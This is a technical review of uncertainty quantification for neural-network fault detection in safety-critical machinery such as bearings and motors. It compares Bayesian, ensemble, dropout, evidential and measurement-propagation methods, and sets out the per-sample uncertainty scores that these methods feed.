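# Uncertainty quantification for neural-network fault detection in safety-critical systems: what model-level and sample-level measures can and cannot certify

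## Fault detection, its errors and two levels of uncertainty

Fault detection means deciding from sensor readings whether a machine is healthy. Engineers do it for engines, bearings, power lines, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, and many now use neural networks, which learn from recorded examples to tell healthy signals from faulty ones. In the simplest case, a network returns one answer. A distribution-based detector returns a probability distribution over the possible answers, or a set of answers that engineers treat as a distribution. Engineers then use it to compute numbers meant to express how much an answer should be trusted. This is called uncertainty quantification, and it matters most where a wrong answer can kill people.

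### A bearing and its sensor

A rolling bearing supports a rotating shaft on balls or rollers that run between an inner ring, which usually turns with the shaft, and an outer ring fixed in the housing. When a pit or crack forms on one of these surfaces, each pass over it causes a small shock, which an accelerometer on the housing records as vibration. Software divides the readings into short windows, and the detector classifies each window as one sample. Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications*, turn each window into an image of its frequencies over time. A network then labels the image "healthy" or as one of the fault types in its training data. They reserve "detection" for finding that something is wrong and "diagnosis" for naming the fault. This kind of network does both, since any label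 other than "healthy" amounts to an alarm.

The windows are very short. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from Case Western Reserve University, a widely used laboratory benchmark. Each window contains 1,024 readings taken at 12,000 per second, so it lasts about 85 milliseconds, or two and a half turns of the shaft. In the paper's second data set, from Jiangnan University, the same number of readings at 50,000 per second covers only a fifth to a third of a turn. The engineer chooses the window length, and every error rate per window depends on it.

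### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is an alarm when there is no fault. A missed detection is no alarm when there is one. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, give each its own rate: the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy samples that raise an alarm, and the missed-detection rate is the share of faulty samples that raise none. If *p* is the fraction of all samples that are faulty, then

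accuracy = 1 − (1 − *p*) × (false-alarm rate) − *p* × (missed-detection rate).

When faults are rare, the last term is close to zero. With *p* at 1%, a detector that always outputs "healthy" misses every fault but is still correct 99% of the time. Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

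How to set it depends on the consequences of each error. Vieira and colleagues call a missed detection "significantly more costly" in industrial maintenance, and the difference can be far greater where lives depend on the machine. On 29 April 2016, the main rotor of an EC 225 helicopter came off in level flight near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people on board died. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy* (2018) traced the accident to a fatigue fracture in a gear of the main gearbox. The fracture had started in the outer race of the bearing inside that gear. The flight recorder picked up mechanical noise immediately before the rotor separated, and the crew had no warning before that.

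An alarm can also come too late to count as a detection. In February 2023 a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. The public radio outlet LAist reported the readings from three trackside detectors: 38 degrees Fahrenheit above the surrounding air, then 103 degrees eleven miles later, then 253 degrees after another nineteen miles. Only the third reading was high enough to trigger an alarm, and the bearing failed as the train slowed. The US National Transportation Safety Board, in *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), counted 38 derailed cars, including 11 tank cars with hazardous materials. It attributed the late warning to the difficulty of measuring temperature inside a bearing, the railway's operating procedures and the spacing of the detectors. A threshold below 103 degrees would have stopped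 this train nineteen miles earlier, but would presumably also have stopped some trains with sound bearings. These detectors used simple temperature thresholds, but neural-network detectors face the same trade-off between late alarms and false ones.

A single false alarm does little harm, but large numbers of them do. Suppose a detector judges 85-millisecond windows back to back and each positive window raises its own alarm. It makes some 42,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives more than 400 false alarms an hour on a healthy machine. False alarms can also mislead the search for a fault's cause. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that runs several tests on a machine, each sensitive to certain faults, and infers the cause from the tests that raise an alarm. A test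 that raises no alarm leaves the true cause on the list of candidates, but a false alarm removes it. False alarms are therefore the more damaging error for this method, the opposite of Vieira and colleagues' ranking. The two judgements concern different stages, and a plant that uses both stages has to consider both judgements when setting its thresholds.

### How working conditions depart from training

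Test results measure a detector's performance under the conditions of the test data. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in training and in use, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an input of a kind the training data did not contain.

The most ordinary shift is a change of load or speed. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues tested a classifier on each operating condition after training it on the others. On the Case Western recordings, where the conditions were motor loads, accuracy was 100% for three loads and 92.27% for the fourth. On the Jiangnan recordings, where they were shaft speeds, accuracy fell to 24.66%, 27.10% and 40.64% for the three speeds. At the speed where accuracy was 40.64%, always predicting the most common class would have scored 50.03%. Speed probably does not explain the whole gap between the two datasets, because the rigs and the physical length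 of the windows also differ. The classifier averaged two tree-based models with a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, so it was not a neural network. The logistic regression alone reached 57.91% at the speed where the combined classifier scored 40.64%, so the loss of accuracy depends on the model as well as the shift.

A sensor can also degrade while the machine stays the same. Zhou and colleagues consider four common sensor faults: a bias, which adds a constant to every reading; a drift, which grows with time; a scaling fault, which multiplies the readings; and a loss of precision, which scatters them. The bearing may be healthy, yet the network receives a window unlike any in its training data.

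A fault type missing from the training data poses a different problem, because a standard classifier has no correct class for it. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) compare this to showing a bird to a network trained only on cats and dogs. The picture is valid but belongs to another task. Similarly, a network trained only on healthy bearings and cracks in the two rings must still assign a damaged ball to one of those classes. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a network will classify even random numbers as healthy or faulty. New fault types are hard to rule out in safety-critical plants because the equipment is reliable and engineers have few failures to record.

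Even replacing a part can amount to a shift. Vieira and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which accuracy dropped from near 100% to around 40–60% when the test bearings were different physical objects from the training bearings. Having fewer bearings to train on could also have contributed to the drop, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. Performance still fell on bearings that were not in the training data, because the model had partly learned to recognise individual bearings. They also cite a review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 in which only six split their data rigorously, so many published accuracies for bearings are probably higher than a plant that replaces its parts would get.

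### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide a prediction's uncertainty into two parts. They attribute one part, aleatoric uncertainty, to noise or ambiguity in the data, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler, where each new reading is as noisy as the last. Early faults also produce aleatoric uncertainty. *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* (2019) describes faults so slight that their signals resemble both healthy and faulty operation. For example, a bearing with its first tiny pit may produce signal windows that fit "healthy" and "faulty" equally well.

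Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more varied data can reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a training set with one cat and a hundred dogs, from which a network learns dogs tolerably but needs more cats to learn cats well. Similarly, a bearing detector's training data might lack ball faults, or any recordings at 600 revolutions per minute.

The distinction is attractive because the two kinds call for different responses. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that aleatoric uncertainty should not by itself trigger an alarm, because the detector can widen its threshold to allow for the noise and still give a reliable diagnosis. High epistemic uncertainty means the conditions are unfamiliar, so they withhold the diagnosis. To illustrate this, they trained ten networks on noisy samples of *y* = *x*³ with *x* between −2 and 2, and tested them from −3 to 3.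 The estimated epistemic uncertainty appeared in the two outer ranges, where the networks had no training data.

In real machines, the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than in the cubic-curve example, and it depends on the model and its inputs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can resolve some of what a simpler one has to treat as irreducible noise. For example, if a detector receives only vibration data, variations in shaft speed look like random scatter. With a speed sensor added, the network can learn much of that scatter.

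Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two-way split, sets out three incompatible definitions: disagreement among the models that remain plausible, the size of the set of plausible models, and how well the training data cover the input. Suppose that training leaves only two plausible networks, and that for one window the first assigns probability 1 to "healthy" and the second assigns probability 1 to an inner-ring crack. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum by the first definition, because the networks disagree completely, but close to its minimum by the second, because only two networks remain plausible.

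*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) observes that an uncertainty estimate is itself an output of the model, so it depends on how well the model generalises. Under every definition, the model may therefore give a wrong answer with low uncertainty on an unfamiliar input. Experiments are needed to establish whether this happens often in fault detection.

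### Two meanings of "model uncertainty"

Much of the literature uses "model uncertainty" to mean epistemic uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares usage across several fields, explains that in machine learning the term usually refers to uncertainty about the network's weights after training, because other weights would have fitted the training data about as well and might have given a different answer. Engineers nevertheless compute this quantity separately for each input because, according to Valdenegro-Toro, the uncertainty appears only when an input passes through the model and produces a prediction. The same network can therefore have low model uncertainty for one window and high for the next.

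"Model uncertainty" can also describe how a detector behaves over a collection of data. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which concerns a space launcher, averages the detector's confidence over groups of test runs and treats low averages as a sign of model uncertainty. Such an average cannot identify a doubtful run. An average of 0.7 over ten runs may come from ten runs at 0.7, or from five at 0.95 and five at 0.45. By contrast, *UBMF* (2025), a framework for fault diagnosis with scarce data, classes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as "sample uncertainty".

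*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) criticises well-known work for linking a model's own uncertainty with measures of performance such as classification accuracy. A model's uncertainty is the spread of its predictions. Accuracy comes from comparing those predictions with the true answers, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. For example, a network can be confident and wrong on every window from a new kind of fault.

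It is safer to name a measure by what it describes. A model-level measure is one number that describes the detector over a whole body of data, such as its missed-detection rate or its calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies). A sample-level measure is a number for one input, such as the entropy of the prediction for one window, which is high when the probability is spread over many answers. The epistemic uncertainty of a window is therefore a sample-level measure, whatever its traditional name, and its average over a test set is a model-level measure.

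### Three senses of "certify"

Arguments that a detector is safe often use uncertainty measures, and "certify" can mean at least three things in these arguments. In its strictest sense, it means proving a statistical bound under stated assumptions. Mohammadi and colleagues take a similar approach to setting an alarm threshold. Their detector compares each sensor reading with the value predicted by a model of healthy operation, and the difference is the residual. If healthy residuals follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the spread that the networks predict, then an alarm at 2.576 predicted standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. But if the true spread is twice the predicted one, the same threshold produces false alarms about 20% of the time. The calculation also doesn't give a missed-detection rate, because it uses no information about what faults look like.

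A regulator certifies in another sense, by approving a system for use after examining evidence about the whole system, which may include a statistical bound. Sometimes "certify", or a similar word such as "trustworthy", offers only informal reassurance. Zhou and colleagues call their diagnosis trustworthy because the network passes windows with large uncertainty to an expert. They support this with experiments on one public bearing data set, using three kinds of OOD input: random numbers, a fault type left out of training and simulated sensor faults. These experiments provide evidence about the cases they cover, but they do not establish an upper limit on the error rate in a plant.

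The claims an operator might want to make also differ in kind. "This detector misses fewer than one fault in a thousand on pumps of this type" is about a population of machines and faults. "An engineer should look at this window" is about a single input. "The detector will notice when conditions have changed" is about data nobody has collected yet. For each claim, we need to know which measure can support it, at which level, and in what sense of "certify".

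## How a neural network gives a distribution instead of a single answer

A network computes its output from the sensor readings and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary network gives the same output every time if both are fixed. To get a distribution, engineers can make the network output probabilities, repeat the calculation with different weights, or carry the sensors' known error through the calculation. These approaches capture different sources of uncertainty, and some need ten times as much computing as others.

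### Softmax probabilities

Most classifiers already produce something that looks like a distribution. The last layer computes a score *z* for each of the *K* classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*_K)].

The softmax function converts scores of 2, 0 and −1 for "healthy", "inner-ring crack" and "outer-ring crack" into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The network runs only once at inference, so the probabilities require almost no extra computation.

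Softmax outputs can represent aleatoric uncertainty for windows like those in the training data. If half of the training windows with a certain pattern come from healthy bearings, the loss is lowest when the network gives such windows a 50% probability of being healthy. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes softmax outputs as uncalibrated scores with no basis in probability theory, which is a little too strong for these windows. However, the outputs come from a single set of weights, so they leave out epistemic uncertainty.

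Far from the training data, softmax can give one class a higher probability without better evidence for it. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. When the input to such a network is large, the scores grow roughly in proportion to it. Unless the software rescales the readings first, a sensor fault that doubles every reading could therefore double the scores to 4, 0 and −2 and raise the probability of "healthy" from 84% to 98%.

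### Averaging over many sets of weights

Ordinary training selects one set of weights. The Bayesian approach keeps all possible sets and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior distribution p(*w*) over the weights *w*. Bayes' rule combines this with the training data *D* to give the posterior distribution p(*w* | *D*), which is high for weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The prediction for an input *x* is an average over the posterior:

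p(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ p(*y* | *x*, *w*) p(*w* | *D*) d*w*.

The left-hand side is the predictive distribution. Inside the integral, p(*y* | *x*, *w*) is the output of the network with one fixed set of weights, such as its softmax probabilities. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a realistic network, because the posterior contains a normalising constant that is itself an integral over all possible weights. Practical methods instead take *M* sets of weights, run the network with each, and average:

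p(*y* | *x*, *D*) ≈ (1/*M*) × [p(*y* | *x*, *w*₁) + … + p(*y* | *x*, *w*_M)].

Suppose five sets of weights give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for a crack. The average is 0.58. It would also be 0.58 if all five sets gave that value, but then every output would indicate that the window is ambiguous, whereas here three outputs point to a crack and two point to no crack. The individual outputs are therefore worth keeping, since engineers interpret their spread as epistemic uncertainty.

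Dropout, variational methods and ensembles all compute this kind of average, but their sets of weights come from different places. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) attributes much of the difference in their quality to where the weights come from. The posterior of a large network has many separate regions of good weights, called modes. Weights from different modes can fit the training data equally well and still disagree about an unfamiliar input. A method that samples only one mode misses this disagreement and underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

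### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network stores a distribution for each weight instead of a single number. The usual way to train one is variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions *q* and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In the version called Bayes by Backprop, every weight has its own bell curve with a mean and a variance. Training minimises

KL[*q*(*w*) ‖ p(*w*)] − E[log p(*D* | *w*)],

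where the expectation E is over weights drawn from *q*. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* has moved from the prior. The second is the ordinary prediction loss, averaged over the sampled weights. At inference, the software draws a new set of weights for each run and averages the outputs. Klein uses 30 runs and considers that a minimum for meaningful estimates.

This doubles the number of parameters. Valdenegro-Toro warns that the random sampling also makes the loss fluctuate, training takes several times more passes through the data, and large models may not converge. Flipout steadies training by giving each example in a batch its own random perturbation of the weights. Engineers can also restrict the distributions to the last layer, which is faster but gives poorer uncertainty estimates.

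A separate bell curve for each weight also covers only one mode. Markov chain Monte Carlo can in principle cover them all, because it moves through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as the most faithful of these methods but very computationally demanding, and report that approximations needing less computation often differ substantially from its results. It therefore serves mainly as a reference for judging other methods.

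### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, it sets a random selection of units to zero, typically between 10% and 50%. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each run on the same window uses a different random part of the network and gives a slightly different answer. The average of the runs approximates the predictive distribution, with each pattern of dropped units acting as one set of weights.

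A network that already contains dropout layers needs no retraining, which probably explains much of the method's popularity. However, the estimates are crude. All the partial networks come from one trained network, so they are highly correlated and stay within a single mode. The dropout rate controls both how strongly training resists memorisation and how much the runs scatter, so tuning it for accuracy also changes the reported uncertainty.

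Two small experiments show dropout's weakness. Valdenegro-Toro fitted a noisy sine curve with training sets of different sizes. An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty clearly fell as the training set grew, but dropout's seemed to stay the same, although it did fall on a classification task. Klein reports a similar test in which dropout failed to raise epistemic uncertainty outside the training range, apart from one peak with one type of unit. These are toy problems, but they make it easy to see where the training data stop.

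### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually five, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Training brings each network to a different solution, typically in a different mode. At inference, all of the networks run on the same window, and for a classifier, the software averages their softmax probabilities.

Ensembles lack the formal derivation of variational methods, but Gillis and Trappenberg call them the practical gold standard because they have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods in several independent comparisons. They also caution that the advantage narrows once engineers calibrate the individual networks, and that methods needing fewer resources can recover much of the benefit. The main drawback is that five networks need five times the training, memory and computing of one.

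Attempts to reduce this computation show how much variety among members matters. BatchEnsemble lets the members share most of their weights and gives each a small separate adjustment. Its members give nearly identical outputs, so it behaves much like a single network. Even a full ensemble has less variety than its size suggests, because every member is trained on the same recordings. If no recording contains a ball fault, all five networks may classify a damaged ball as healthy, and nothing in the method forces them to disagree.

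### Networks that output a mean and a variance

Detectors that use residuals need a network that predicts a reading instead of a class, so softmax is no help. A common solution gives the network two outputs for each input *x*: a mean *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which together describe a bell curve. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) gives, up to a constant, as

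*L* = ½ log *σ*²(*x*) + (*y* − *μ*(*x*))² / (2*σ*²(*x*)).

The measured value *y* is a direct training target for the mean *μ*, but the data contain no target for the variance *σ*², so the network learns it indirectly through the loss. When the error *y* − *μ* is large, a larger variance shrinks the second term, while the first term penalises unnecessarily large variance. For a single data point, the loss is lowest when *σ*² equals the squared error. One run of the trained network therefore gives both a prediction and an estimate of the noise at that input (aleatoric uncertainty).

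Training can make the variance too small or too large. If the network fits some training points almost perfectly, it can keep lowering the loss by shrinking their variance towards zero. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) notes that researchers described this variance collapse in the 1990s. If the network starts with a poor prediction, it can instead raise the variance, after which it hardly corrects the prediction. This is because the gradient of the loss with respect to *μ*, which determines the size of the correction, is (*μ* − *y*)/*σ*². For an error of 2 degrees, the gradient's size is 2 with a variance of 1, but only 0.02 with a variance of 100.

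Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, identified the loss as the cause. Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by its predicted variance raised to the power β. With β = 0.5, the gradient in the example becomes 0.2 instead of 0.02, so the network still learns from the point. They found considerable improvements across a range of tasks. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) instead estimates the variance after training, from the network's internal features. It also warns that features learned for the mean alone may be poorly suited to predicting variance.

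Adding more networks to an ensemble may not fix the problem, because the members usually train with the same loss. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) suggests that the effect is worst with training sets of intermediate size, and that dropout and Bayes by Backprop are less directly exposed to it. The paper presents this as a plausible explanation but does not prove it.

Both failures matter for an alarm that depends on the predicted spread, such as the one Mohammadi and colleagues set at 2.576 standard deviations. A collapsed variance produces false alarms, while an inflated variance causes the alarm to miss faults. If the network predicts three times the true spread, for example, a reading has to deviate by 7.7 true standard deviations before the alarm sounds.

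### Evidential and other single-pass methods

Running a network many times is often impractical, so several methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty from one run. Evidential networks replace the softmax probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. In the original version, the network outputs evidence *e*ₖ ≥ 0 for each class *k*. The probability of class *k* is (*e*ₖ + 1)/*S* and the uncertainty is *K*/*S*, where *K* is the number of classes and *S* is the total evidence plus *K*.

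With four classes and no evidence, each class gets a probability of 25% and the uncertainty is 1. With 24 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still 25%, but the uncertainty drops to 0.04. An evidential network can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar window from a familiar but ambiguous one, which softmax cannot do. In *Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis with Uncertainty Estimation Through Evidential Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this method to machine faults with few changes to a standard network and reported that it detected unknown fault classes effectively.

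Training data do not directly specify how much evidence a network should report. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the result depends heavily on an extra term in the loss, and that basic evidential networks tend to be overconfident on inputs very far from the training data. A variant called prior networks addresses this by including out-of-distribution examples in training. In fault detection, this requires guessing what unknown faults will look like, so a poor guess limits how well the method works.

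Another group of methods measures how close a window is to the training data. The layers before the last one turn each window into a list of features. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, for example, fits one bell curve per class to the features of the training windows. A new window whose features lie in a region with few training examples gets high epistemic uncertainty, while the ordinary softmax output represents aleatoric uncertainty. This works only if windows that differ from the training data also have different features. Training a classifier doesn't require it to preserve differences that don't help separate the known classes, so it may map a new fault onto the same features as a known one. The method therefore constrains the weights during training to preserve distances between inputs. Even so, Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the reliability of such estimates depends on the network's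 design and training.

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning* (2024), a similar industrial proposal, builds multivariate normal distributions into an otherwise ordinary network to estimate both kinds of uncertainty without a full Bayesian network. The experiments were on a gearbox and on bevel gears from aircraft engines. The framework lets a person intervene when the diagnosis fails.

### Propagating the uncertainty of the sensor

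Metrology, the science of measurement, approaches the problem from the other end. Every instrument has a limited accuracy, which the manufacturer usually states. The ISO *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) contains standard rules for working out how this affects any quantity computed from the readings. If a result is *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) and the errors in the readings are independent, its uncertainty *u* follows from

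*u*² = (∂*f*/∂*x*₁)² *u*₁² + … + (∂*f*/∂*x*ₙ)² *u*ₙ².

A neural network is also a function of its readings, so the same rule applies. *Input Data Measurement Uncertainty Propagation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Carratu', Gallo and colleagues, 2025) develops a general framework for applying it, with the aim of treating networks as measuring instruments.

Mari, Bucci and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Measurement Uncertainty on Fault Diagnosis Systems*, applied the rule to electric motors. They start from the accelerometer's stated uncertainty of ±2% of full scale and work through the network layer by layer. A unit that sums inputs with weights *w*ᵢ and uncertainties *u*ᵢ has an uncertainty of √(Σ *w*ᵢ² *u*ᵢ²). A ReLU unit passes on the uncertainty if its input is positive and otherwise sets it to zero. At the output, a sigmoid function converts each class's score into a probability *s*,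 and they multiply the score's uncertainty by *s*(1 − *s*). Each class probability then has a band that extends three times its uncertainty on either side. If the band of the most probable class overlaps the band of another class, the system returns "unclassifiable" and the analysis starts again.

They tested this on four new 1.5-kilowatt induction motors of the same model. One remained healthy. In the others, they soldered two turns of the winding together, cut away part of the ring that connects the rotor bars, or drilled a one-millimetre hole in a rotor bar. They recorded vibration at 14 speeds and divided it into one-second windows, of which 19,992 were for testing. Separate networks learned from vibration along different axes:

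| | x-axis | y-axis |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the system accepts every answer | 214 | 897 |
| Errors among the answers it still gives | 124 | 295 |
| Correct answers it withholds | 175 | 838 |
| Share of windows it calls unclassifiable | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Error rate before and after | 1.1% → 0.6% | 4.5% → 1.6% |

The rule removed 42% of the errors on one axis and 67% on a second, while withholding a modest number of answers. On the third axis, the network reached only 25% accuracy, no better than guessing among four classes, and Mari and colleagues did not analyse it further.

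These results are encouraging, but the study compares the rule only with accepting every answer, and a simple cutoff on the probabilities might do nearly as well. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 for a probability of 50% and only about 0.01 for 99%, so bands are narrow wherever the network is confident. The rule may therefore mostly reject windows with two similar class probabilities. Confident mistakes also usually have narrow bands, which explains why the rule misses many errors.

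The formulas also leave out covariance terms, although units in the same layer share inputs and therefore have related errors. If two units both copy one reading and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the errors cancel completely, but the formula gives 1.4 times the original uncertainty. If the next unit adds them, the true uncertainty is twice the original, but the formula again gives 1.4 times.

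More fundamentally, the calculation treats the weights as exact, so it accounts for the sensor's error but not for what the network has not learned. Mari and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier could fail on a ring defect of another size. The data for each condition also came from a single motor, and the training and test windows came from the same recordings. From such data, a network may partly learn to recognise the individual machine, as Vieira and colleagues found with bearings.

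### Sampling weights with a diffusion process

Industrial researchers are also looking for better ways to sample the posterior. Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler*, use a diffusion process, a random path made of many small steps. Each path starts with all the weights at zero. At every step, the software adds random noise and a push *u* computed by a second network, and after 100 steps the path arrives at one complete set of weights *θ*. The second network learns pushes that make the end points follow the posterior, by minimising

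E[ ∫ ‖*u*‖² / (2*γ*) d*t* − log( π(*θ*) / N(*θ*) ) ].

The first term keeps the pushes small relative to the noise strength *γ*. In the second, π is the posterior and N is the bell curve that the noise alone would produce, so the term rewards end points that fit the data. The posterior's normalising constant only shifts the loss by a fixed amount, so training doesn't require its value. After training, the software generates *n* sets of weights, and each prediction takes *n* runs of the main network. That network outputs a mean and a variance, so the method covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

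Ma and colleagues tested the diffusion sampler on two soft sensors, which are models that estimate quantities that are slow or difficult to measure. One estimated the carbon monoxide left after a stage of a real ammonia plant, from 26 continuous measurements. They compared how often the true value fell inside the predicted intervals with how often it should have. With four sets of weights, the average gap was 0.9 percentage points for the diffusion sampler, 2.1 for a deep ensemble, 7.6 for dropout and 9.1 for variational inference. A single network had a gap of 3.2 points, so dropout and variational inference did worse than using one network. An alternative sampler, Stein variational gradient descent, had a slightly smaller gap of 0.6 points but predicted the carbon monoxide less accurately.

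The ranking depends on the task. On a simulated penicillin fermentation with a simple linear model, variational inference came second with a gap of 4.9 points, behind the diffusion sampler at 4.3 and ahead of the ensemble at 6.5. Neither task involved detecting faults. The ammonia model was also small, with a single hidden layer of 32 units for the mean, so it is unclear how well the sampler would work on the much larger networks common in vibration analysis.

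### Comparing the methods and their cost

The table assumes that a plant already has an ordinary trained network and wants to add uncertainty estimates.

| Method | Runs per window | Retraining needed | Source of uncertainty represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | None | Aleatoric |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Often dozens | None if the network has dropout layers | Epistemic, within one mode; aleatoric from each run's output |
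| Variational Bayesian network | About 30 or more | Full, with twice the parameters | Both, within one mode |
| Deep ensemble | Usually 5 | One full training per member | Both, across several modes |
| Mean and variance outputs | 1 | Yes, with a new output and loss | Aleatoric |
| Evidential network | 1 | Yes, with a new output and loss | Both, if the evidence is well calibrated |
| Feature density | 1 | Yes, with constrained weights | Epistemic from density, aleatoric from softmax |
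| GUM propagation | 1, plus the uncertainty calculation | None | Stated error of the sensor |
| Diffusion sampler | 4 to 128 in the ammonia test | Train the sampler, then generate weights | Both |

Detectors often run on small processors mounted near the machine, where there is less computing power for extra runs. Klein measured several methods on the ARM Cortex-A72, the processor of the Raspberry Pi 4. A small image classifier took 8.2 milliseconds to process 128 images, and an ensemble of ten took 81.7. A design with one shared network and ten separate last layers took 7.9 milliseconds, about the same as the single network. With a much smaller network, the ten last layers made up most of the computation and the time roughly tripled.

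Klein also replaced the repeated runs of a variational network with a single pass that carries means and variances through every layer. This resembles GUM propagation, except that the uncertainty starts in the weights instead of the sensor. The single pass was up to 4,200 times faster than 30 sampled runs. Running the network once instead of 30 times can explain a factor of only about 30, so most of the gain must come from software. The sampled version ran in a general-purpose library, while Klein compiled and tuned the single pass for the processor. Compared with an equally tuned ordinary network, the single pass took about 4 times as long for one small model and 13 times as long for another.

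On a processor of this class, a well-tuned ensemble of small networks can easily keep up with 85-millisecond windows. Microcontrollers are more limited and may run out of memory before they run out of time. The board that Mari and colleagues chose has a 120-megahertz Cortex-M4 and about 2 megabytes of storage. Connecting the 10,000 readings in one of their windows to 64 units would take 640,000 weights, or 2.56 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. With each weight compressed to one byte, one such network would fit, but an ensemble of five would still need 3.2 megabytes.

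## Measuring uncertainty for a single sample

A deep ensemble gives several output distributions for one window of sensor data. An operator cannot act on a list of distributions, so engineers condense it into one number, a sample-level measure of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg treat this step as largely separate from the choice of method, because any method that produces several predictions works with most of the measures below. The choice of measure still matters, because two measures computed from the same outputs can rank the same windows differently.

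### Scores from class probabilities

Suppose *M* members each give a probability *p*ₘ(*k*) to every class *k*, and let *p̄*(*k*) be the average over the members. The simplest score is one minus the highest average probability:

1 − max *p̄*(*k*).

If the average probability of "healthy" is 84%, the score is 0.16. A single network is enough to compute the score, but the score does not depend on how the other 16% is spread, so it is the same whether that 16% falls on one fault or is divided among ten.

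Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H(*p̄*) = −Σ *p̄*(*k*) log *p̄*(*k*).

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at log *K*, when all *K* classes have the same probability. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and the maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten. Entropies from detectors with different numbers of classes are therefore not directly comparable. Some papers use bits instead, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

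The entropy of the average can be high for two reasons: every member may be unsure, or confident members may contradict each other. To tell these apart, engineers also compute the average of the members' own entropies and subtract it:

mutual information = H(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) × [H(*p*₁) + … + H(*p*_M)].

The mutual information is zero when all members give the same distribution, and it grows as they diverge. Researchers usually call it the epistemic uncertainty, the average member entropy the aleatoric uncertainty, and H(*p̄*) the total uncertainty.

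### Four networks and one window

Suppose four ensemble members each estimate the probability that a window comes from a faulty bearing. The table gives the scores for three sets of estimates, with entropies in nats.

| | All four give 0.5 | Two give 0.99, two give 0.01 | All four give 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a fault | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One minus the highest probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
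| Entropy of the average | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Average member entropy | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 | 0 |

If all four networks give 0.5, the usual interpretation is that the window itself is ambiguous. The operator should try to get a better signal, for example by recording for longer or adding a sensor. If two networks give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the total entropy is the same, but the training data allow two opposite answers. An expert may be able to classify the window, and labelled recordings from similar conditions would help the next round of training. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with photographs. A human can be asked about an unfamiliar object that is clearly visible, but if something blocks the view, a new picture is needed.

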